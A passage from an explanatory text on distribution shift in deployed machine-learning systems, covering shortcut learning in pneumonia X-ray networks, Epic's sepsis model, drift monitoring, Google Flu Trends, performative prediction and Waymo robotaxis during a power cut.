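| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital system did worse at the other, by 0.055 and 0.085. Neither was significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the results there are imprecise.

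The 0.931 in the bottom row is odd, because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that test set. Pairs of images from different hospitals explain the difference. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If you draw one of each at random, in about 73% of cases the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A program that always ranks Mount Sinai images higher gets all of these pairs right. In another 25% of cases, both images come from the same hospital system, so the program ranks them equally and each pair counts as half. The total is an AUC of about 0.86, even though the program uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and measured 0.861.

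At a threshold that catches at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both collections raised false alarms on 29% of the pneumonia-free images in the combined test set and 77% of the pneumonia-free images from Indiana.

### How the network could use the hospital as a clue

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but it wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may have left traces throughout the images.

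This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers varied how useful the clue was. They assembled five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospital systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
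|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network was about equally accurate inside and outside. As the hospital became a better predictor, the inside score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error, so the exact order of the last column is uncertain, but in all four unbalanced collections the gap between inside and outside was too large to be due to chance.

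Pooling data from several sites is a common way to broaden training data, but here it let the network use the hospital as a shortcut, which it could not have done with data from either site alone. Pooling may still have helped a little, since the network trained on both collections scored highest of the three in Indiana. The main problem was the 0.931 score, which would have misled a buyer about the product.

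The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the scanner type as a clue to pneumonia there too. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

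A model that relies on a shortcut can even pass external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and in the NIH data these tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with the condition. A network that detects tubes might do well on data from every hospital and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube.

Zech and colleagues could not identify every difference between the sites. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that extracted diagnoses from Mount Sinai's reports counted a mention of possible pneumonia as a case. The same image could therefore get a different label at another hospital, which is a concept shift in addition to the change in prevalence.

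### Underspecification

In the pneumonia experiment, the shortcut raised the test score, so training favoured it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes a different problem, in which many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use, and nothing in the developers' procedure identifies the right one.

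Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average duration D of an infection. In the first weeks, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is ten days, but also if β is 0.4 and D is five days, so both versions fit early case counts equally well. In the standard model, however, 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic and 15% at the peak of the second.

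Training leaves far more undetermined in a neural network than this, since even the network in the pneumonia study had about seven million adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same ImageNet classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy on some kinds of corrupted picture varied many times more. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern when the researchers tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The tumour classifiers of Miller and colleagues seem to be another case, since they did equally well at familiar hospitals but performed very differently from one another at a new one.

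To choose between such models, developers need a test on which the models give different predictions, and to design one they have to guess what will change.

### Training against shortcuts

Several training methods try to rule out shortcuts from the start. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. If the training examples fall into groups g, each with a share p_g of the data and an expected loss R_g(f), the objective is

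minimise over f: Σ p_g × R_g(f)

Small groups barely count in this sum. In the combined X-ray collection, NIH patients with pneumonia make up 1,353 of 154,516 images, so a network that missed every one of them would lose less than a percentage point of accuracy. Group-robust training, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) developed for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of the worst group:

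minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f)

The algorithm repeatedly increases the weight of the groups with the highest loss, then adjusts the network. A network that based its predictions on the hospital would fail on NIH patients with pneumonia and Mount Sinai patients without it, so its worst-group loss would stay high until it relied on other features.

A low worst-group loss also guarantees a low expected loss on any mixture of the groups, because that expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. The guarantee doesn't cover Indiana, which is not a mixture of the other two. Sagawa and colleagues also found that a large network can fit every training example, which makes the training loss nearly zero in all groups and leaves nothing to reweight. The method worked once they restrained the network more strongly than usual, and worst-group accuracy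 rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on their three tasks. However, developers must know the groups in advance, and they can easily overlook one, as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai show.

Invariant risk minimisation, from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same everywhere. The network has two parts. Φ turns an input into features, and w turns the features into an answer. With R_e for the expected loss in environment e (a hospital, say), the objective is

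minimise over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the best possible choice for Φ in each environment taken separately

Since this is hard to compute, the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds the squared slope of each R_e with respect to w as a penalty. A slope of zero means that no small rescaling of the outputs would reduce the loss in that environment. The best-known demonstration used handwritten digits in two colours. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way relied on colour and got about 17% of the test digits right, while one trained with the invariant method got about 67%. The best possible result was 75%, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits.

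X-rays are harder for this method. When 34% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 1% at another, the same shadow on the lung means pneumonia more often at the first, so even a medically sound feature fails the requirement. Developers would first have to even out the prevalence, and in the experiment by Zech and colleagues that step alone closed the gap with Indiana.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. They trained each method on all but one domain and tested it on the remaining one. Earlier researchers had often tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and the same search over settings. With this setup,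 no method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also stressed that developers have to choose a method's settings without any data from the new domain, which earlier papers had tended to overlook, and that this choice can matter as much as the method.

Some later techniques have done better, mostly with little change to the training objective. Cha and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's weights over many training steps and gained 1.6 points on new domains. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ordinary networks often learn the right features alongside the shortcut, and that retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set can match more complicated methods. This is promising for known shortcuts, but someone still has to know what to balance.

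### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records. The alarm's first version was much simpler than an X-ray network and used logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and turns the sum into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. Epic developed it with records from three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

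Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the software's scores in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The software had calculated a score every 15 minutes for 27,697 Michigan patients during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The scores had an AUC of 0.63.

With the alarm set at a score of 6, it would have gone off in 6,971 hospital stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, missing 1,709. About one alarm in eight would have been correct. It would have caught 33% of the cases, compared with 18% for an alarm that went off equally often at random. All but 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified received antibiotics in good time anyway.

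Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how the developers defined sepsis. They identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health authorities and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

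Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that should come before use. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. The objection to the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases, and no threshold affects the AUC. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it. The objection about tuning is stronger, as the later version suggests. Some providers had also reported success with the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction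 model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### The surge of alerts in spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

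Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the healthier patients stayed away. If none of these missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients among those who remained or arrived.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the surge in alerts doesn't show that the model had got worse. It may have responded correctly to very ill people. The alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their routines around bacterial sepsis and the new patients had a viral disease.

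### Did the fault lie in the records?

Hospitals document care in different ways, so Michigan's records might explain the low score. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) provides a good test of this, because it kept the hospital and the model the same and varied only which predictions counted. It used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, of which 4.9% involved sepsis.

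| Predictions included | AUC | Cases caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model reached an AUC of 0.87 with complete records, but it was of little use before clinicians acted. Of the alarms in the last row, 5% were correct, which is no better than picking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, came before the patient met the formal criteria. Like the chest tubes in the X-rays, these orders predict the diagnosis very well because a doctor already suspects it. Less information is available early in a stay, which probably explains part of the fall in performance.

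The performance of Epic's second version is further evidence that the records were not to blame. Epic released it in November 2022, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital system trains on its own data, using a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

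Both versions drew on the same patients' records, so the records cannot have been the main obstacle. The developers' choice of what to predict and the use of one fixed set of weights everywhere are more likely causes. Local conditions still matter. Every site in the study had tuned the new version to its own data, and the researchers could not say how it performs without that tuning. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

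The new version still needs a lot of attention from staff. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of patients who set off an alarm had sepsis. Hospitals would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 individual alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The score is also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the test excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

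### Monitoring when the answers come late

A hospital that has validated a model must still find out when conditions change. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe the basic method. A drift detector compares a recent batch of data with a reference batch from a period when the model worked, and raises an alarm when a measure δ of the difference between them exceeds a limit ε:

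δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

For a single quantity such as age, a common choice of δ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To compute it, engineers find the share of patients below each age in both batches and take the largest gap between the two shares. Images have too many dimensions for this, so engineers may instead train a classifier to separate old images from new ones, as they do to estimate Ben-David and colleagues' distance.

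If a hospital had the correct answers, it could skip all this and measure the model's accuracy directly. It could also check calibration, meaning whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney injury models that still ranked patients well even as the predicted risks drifted away from the real ones.

But the correct answers come late or never. Singh noted that doctors can often confirm sepsis only after the fact. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe the same problem in lending, where a borrower may default months after the decision. Engineers therefore monitor the inputs, even though changes in them are only weakly related to changes in accuracy.

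An alarm that detects a change in a model's inputs also doesn't identify the cause. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people listen less, or because a database fault fills the listening counts with zeros. A drift detector can't distinguish the two, although the first calls for a new model and the second for a repair. The researchers used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The estimate was off by only 0.01 when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 after a simulated database fault, where assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of 0.09. Hospital records pass through similar software, so a sudden change in a laboratory value could reflect a real change in patients or a fault in the data.

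Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, show that the size of a shift may reveal little. They tested a model related to CLIP, trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text, on tissue samples from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different scanner. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals and compared the shift with the ordinary variation between reference batches. On two common measures, the shift was about 25 times that variation for both hospitals. On a third, it was about 130 times for one and 270 times for the other.

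The AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second, even though the second had the larger shift on the third measure. Every drift detector had flagged both hospitals. The new scanner at the second hospital changed the images in ways that did not affect how well tumours could be separated from healthy tissue.

Guan and Zhou also suggest monitoring the model's confidence. If p is the predicted probability of a tumour, their simplest index is twice the average distance of p from 0.5, so it is 0 when p is 0.5 for every image and 1 when p is always 0 or 1. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where accuracy collapsed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. Its advantage is that it can be calculated without the correct answers, but the evidence for it is limited. The study really compares two cases, because the 20 batches from one hospital are not independent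 trials. A model can also be wrong with high confidence, in which case the index would be falsely reassuring.

Concept shift is the worst case for this kind of monitoring, because the inputs and the model's confidence can stay the same. A hospital can detect it only by collecting new labels. Suppose the share of correct sepsis alarms falls from 12% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, staff would need to review roughly 470 alarms, which would take most of a year at ten a week.

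A hospital needs many more checked answers if it wants assurance for each group of patients. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer only when they seem reliable and pass other cases to a person. They calculate how many checked answers it takes to certify that at least 90% are right. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 checked answers for an 80% chance of getting the certificate. With 50 groups, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the 50 needs 13,407. The certificate holds only for the distribution that supplied those answers, so a concept shift can invalidate it at any time.

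### What the FDA asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software in the United States when it counts as a device. Under FDA guidance from 2022, this includes software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. Guan and colleagues report that the FDA's list included 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report results for different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor performance after release.

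A significant change to a device can require a new application, which used to make updates awkward. In December 2024, the FDA issued guidance on how manufacturers can seek advance approval for a plan in which they describe the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and what risks it carries. Once the plan is approved, they can retrain a model within its limits without applying again. All of this guidance is non-binding and written for manufacturers, so the local validation that Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend is still largely up to each hospital.

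## Google Flu Trends, and models that change the data they learn from

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu activity from what people typed into its search engine. It should have been easier to keep accurate than a sepsis alarm, because hospitals often learn late, or never, whether an alarm was right, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published flu figures that Google could check its estimates against within a week or two. Even so, Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and from 2011 to 2013 its estimates were almost always too high.

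### How Google turned searches into flu estimates

The CDC collects reports from doctors across the United States and calculates the share of visits that are for flu-like illness. Google wanted to estimate the same figure with a delay of only a day.

Its engineers started with 50 million common search queries and counted how often people in each of nine regions had typed each one, week by week. They tested every query separately against the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and ranked the queries by how well they matched. They then combined the best ones and found that a set of 45 gave the best fit on data they had held back. If Q(t) is the share of searches in week t that used one of these queries, and I(t) is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was

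logit I(t) = α × logit Q(t) + error

Here logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), and α is the same for all regions. For 42 later weeks that the engineers had not used to fit the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Flu usually comes in winter, and so do many other things. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries could match the flu figures by coincidence. "High school basketball" ranked among the top 100 because the basketball season overlaps with the flu season. It was not among the 45 queries the model used, but less obvious seasonal queries may have been. The model could therefore have been partly detecting winter instead of flu, and testing it on one more ordinary winter would not reveal this.

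### Flu in the spring

In spring 2009, a new flu virus, H1N1, spread from Mexico to the United States. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013), Olson, Konty and colleagues added up how far flu-like illness rose above its normal level in each week of this first wave. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's figures and 0.3 in Google's, so Google Flu Trends detected about 3% of the outbreak.

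In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC traced much of the error to changes in what people searched for. Searches for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and for their symptoms, had made up 48% of the model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made these searches less often than the amount of illness would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the official figures. The same volume of searches now corresponded to more flu, which is a concept shift. What the official figures measured may also have changed, because worried people went to the doctor with milder symptoms in the first weeks.

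In September 2009, Google refitted the model with data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 queries, most of them containing the word "flu". Its correlation with the CDC's figures in the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the old model, but the engineers had fitted it to those same weeks. The second wave was a fairer test because most of it came after those weeks. The new model's typical error in that wave was 0.7 percentage points, and the old model's was 2.3.

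### Two years of overestimates

The refitted model later had the opposite fault and overestimated flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were higher than the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the 2012–13 season, Google's estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the official figure peaked at 6.1%. Google's peak also came three weeks late, and at one point its estimate was more than double the official one.

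Even so, Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates explained 90% of the variation in the official figures that season. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so it can stay high when one is nearly twice the other.

Google blamed the overestimates on news coverage, which it thought had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted this. Coverage in 2012–13 was probably no heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic, and it could not explain why the estimates were already about 65% too high at the start of 2012.

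They suggested two other causes. One was relying too much on search data. The selection method could pick up queries that merely followed the season, and the engineers did not use earlier CDC reports to correct the estimates. The other was that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011, the company said it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it said it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both features could lead a person with a cold to search for flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the service's errors.

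The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published its list of queries, so outside researchers could not check which had changed. The company also kept the September 2009 model until autumn 2013, although Cook and colleagues had described a policy of yearly updates.

### What old official figures could do

The amount of flu changes fairly slowly, so the CDC's figure from two weeks ago is already a reasonable estimate for today. The simplest version of this method is

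flu this week = a + b × flu two weeks ago

where a and b are numbers fitted to past data. The table uses a slightly larger version, which also includes older reports and the time of year. The errors are averages, in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Method | Before the 2013 update | 2013–14 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Old CDC reports and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
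| Both, with Google's recent errors | 0.232 | 0.085 |

Before the update, anyone with the CDC's old reports could have made better estimates than Google. Google then reduced the effect of sudden spikes in news coverage and changed its fitting method. After that, the two methods were about equally accurate, although Google's estimate for the 2013–14 peak was still about 30% too high. The combined method did best in both periods. It could correct Google's estimates because the errors persisted. If an estimate was too high two weeks ago, this week's was probably too high too. This correction works even if nobody knows what caused the error.

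The table also supports using search data, because combining it with the official reports gave better estimates than the reports alone. Yang, Santillana and Kou proposed a flu-tracking model that combines the two in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Google stopped publishing its own estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

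### Outside shifts and self-caused shifts

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish shifts that come from outside a model from shifts that the model's own use causes. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses a model. But suppose a model predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, and staff give those patients extra care. If the care works, fewer of them return, and some of the predictions turn out wrong because staff acted on them. Conversely, if doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will appear correct.

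One way to tell the two kinds of shift apart is to ask whether the data would have changed in the same way if the model had given different predictions. For Google Flu Trends, it probably would have. Neither the new virus nor the changes Google made to its search engine depended on the flu estimates. The model would have caused the shift if people had read a high estimate, become worried and searched for flu, but neither Google nor Lazer and colleagues rely on this in their explanations.

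Retraining on new data can help a model catch up after an outside shift, as Google's did in 2009, but if the model itself causes the shift, the retrained version will change the data again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a repeating cycle in which the model in use is never quite right for the data it produces.

### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this cycle a mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and P_θ for the distribution of inputs and answers after someone deploys that model. The expected loss in use is then

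PR(θ) = Σ P_θ(x, y) × L(f_θ(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y)

This is the expected loss from the first section, except that the distribution now depends on the model. Retraining finds the θ′ with the lowest expected loss on P_θ, the distribution of data that the current model θ produces. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, so that θ′ = θ.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

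ε < γ / β

The constant ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the difference between them is the average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a large γ means the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum.

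Suppose two models are a distance of 1 apart. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βε. Since the curvature is at least γ, the minimum moves by at most βε/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

For a simple example, imagine a website that publishes an estimate t of the average rent in a town. Landlords partly copy it, so the average rent becomes m + e × t. The site then retrains by setting its estimate to the new average:

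t′ = m + e × t

With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the size of e, so the theorem requires e to lie between −1 and 1. If m is $500, e is 0.5 and the first estimate is $500, the next estimates are $750, $875 and $937.50, and they approach m/(1 − e) = $1,000. At $1,000 the estimate is correct, so an accuracy check would find no problem, but rents are twice what they would be if landlords ignored the site.

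If e is 1.2, the successive estimates are $500, $1,100, $1,820 and $2,684, and they keep growing. The formula for the stable point gives −$2,500, and every round moves the estimate further from it. This is the same runaway feedback as between the microphone and the loudspeaker.

The theorem also requires the data to respond gradually to changes in the model's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which every outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½, and 1 if it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because a tiny change in the prediction near ½ reverses every outcome.

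Retraining on older data as well can sometimes prevent such swings. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that such methods converge for a broader class of problems. Suppose an app predicts traffic in a tunnel and drivers avoid the tunnel when the prediction is high, so that e is −1.2. With ordinary retraining, the predictions overshoot by more each time. If the app trains on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds, the swings die out. The same change would slow the rise in rents at e = 1.2 but not stop it.

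Even a stable model may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of their constants, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the model predicts 50%. At the stable point, the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But a model that predicts 83% has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the coin then lands heads 77% of the time. The higher prediction makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. Minimising PR(θ) can therefore favour a model that makes people's behaviour more predictable, whether or not that benefits them.

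Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable points lie close to the best model when changes to the model have little effect on the data and the loss meets certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where this guarantee does not apply, and methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest expected loss once deployed.

### Chaos among competing learners

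In the rent and traffic examples, the estimates either settle or grow without limit, so neither example is chaotic. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a bounded system in which several learners predict the same outcome, as hedge funds might predict a price. Each learner divides a total weight of 1 among its features. The outcome moves away from the predictions, and each learner has its own degree of influence on it, just as a fund's influence on a price depends on how much it invests. After each round, the learners adjust their weights by one step instead of retraining from scratch. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

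If the learning rates are small enough relative to the learners' influence, the system generally converges to a stable point, which in this model is also the best one. But for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic when the total influence L is above some threshold. The proof assumes that there are two features, which vary more separately than together, and that all learners have the same learning rate. A single learner with enough influence can produce chaos without any competition, but when there are many learners, their total influence can pass the threshold even if each has little.

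In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, the weight p on the first feature follows the rule

next p = p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)))

The stable point is 0.7, where the slope of this rule is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). Small deviations from it shrink to zero only if the slope is between −1 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.05, this is true for L below about 8.5. Piliouras and Yu show chaotic behaviour at L = 14, where a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. Halving the learning rate would make nearby weights converge to the stable point again.

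Their theorem uses the Li–Yorke definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. This is a weaker guarantee than a positive Lyapunov exponent, because the set may include hardly any of the starting points that occur in practice. The simulations suggest that the chaos is not limited to rare starting points, and it persisted when the learners had only noisy data. The study shows that such chaos is possible but not how common it is, because it contains no data from real markets.

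### Evidence from deployed models

Evidence that deployed models shift their own data is much weaker than the theory. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining with real credit records, but they simulated the borrowers' reactions. Fybish and Susnjak's hospital examples illustrate how a shift could happen but do not measure its size. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses real data on job-training places assigned with the help of predictions. This is closer to actual use, but the data illustrate mathematical bounds and do not establish that a deployed model changed the data it later learned from.

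The mechanism is plausible wherever people act on predictions, but there is little basis for estimating ε in a particular system. Engineers could measure it by giving different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups and comparing the data each group produces, though the results might not apply to everyone. Rodemann and colleagues describe a worst case in which the people in a sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. An app's developers could then see excellent results among existing users and wrongly expect the same from new ones.

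## Waymo's robotaxis: a power cut, school buses, floods and roadworks

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A doctor can ignore a sepsis alarm, but a robotaxi's software steers and brakes the car directly, and every car runs much the same software.

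Hodge and colleagues divide a self-driving system into four stages. Sensors record the surroundings, perception models identify objects such as buses and cones in the recordings, a planner predicts what may happen next and chooses an action, and controllers carry it out. A car can therefore recognise an unusual situation correctly and still do the wrong thing.

Most of the evidence about why Waymo's cars failed comes from Waymo. The company published an account of the power cut and described the other failures in recall reports, which manufacturers write themselves and submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In a software recall, Waymo sends out an update or restricts where the cars may drive, and seldom needs to take them to a garage. It can do either without contacting anyone else because it owns all its cars.

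### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a car sometimes first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should go. With so many signals out, the requests arrived faster than usual and a backlog formed, so some cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed.

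Waymo suspended the service that evening and told its cars to pull over. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, says he phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking some emergency vehicles.

A simple model of a queue shows how suddenly such a delay can appear. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that remote staff can clear μ = 10 requests a minute and that λ requests arrive each minute. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to answer, the average time from request to answer is

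T = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 1 minute | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes | 99 |
| 12 | grows without limit | grows by 2 a minute |

To derive the formula, let ρ = λ/μ, the share of time that staff are busy. Over a long period, the number of open requests must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back to n, which makes each number ρ times as likely as the one before it. The average number of open requests is then ρ/(1 − ρ), and dividing this by λ gives T.

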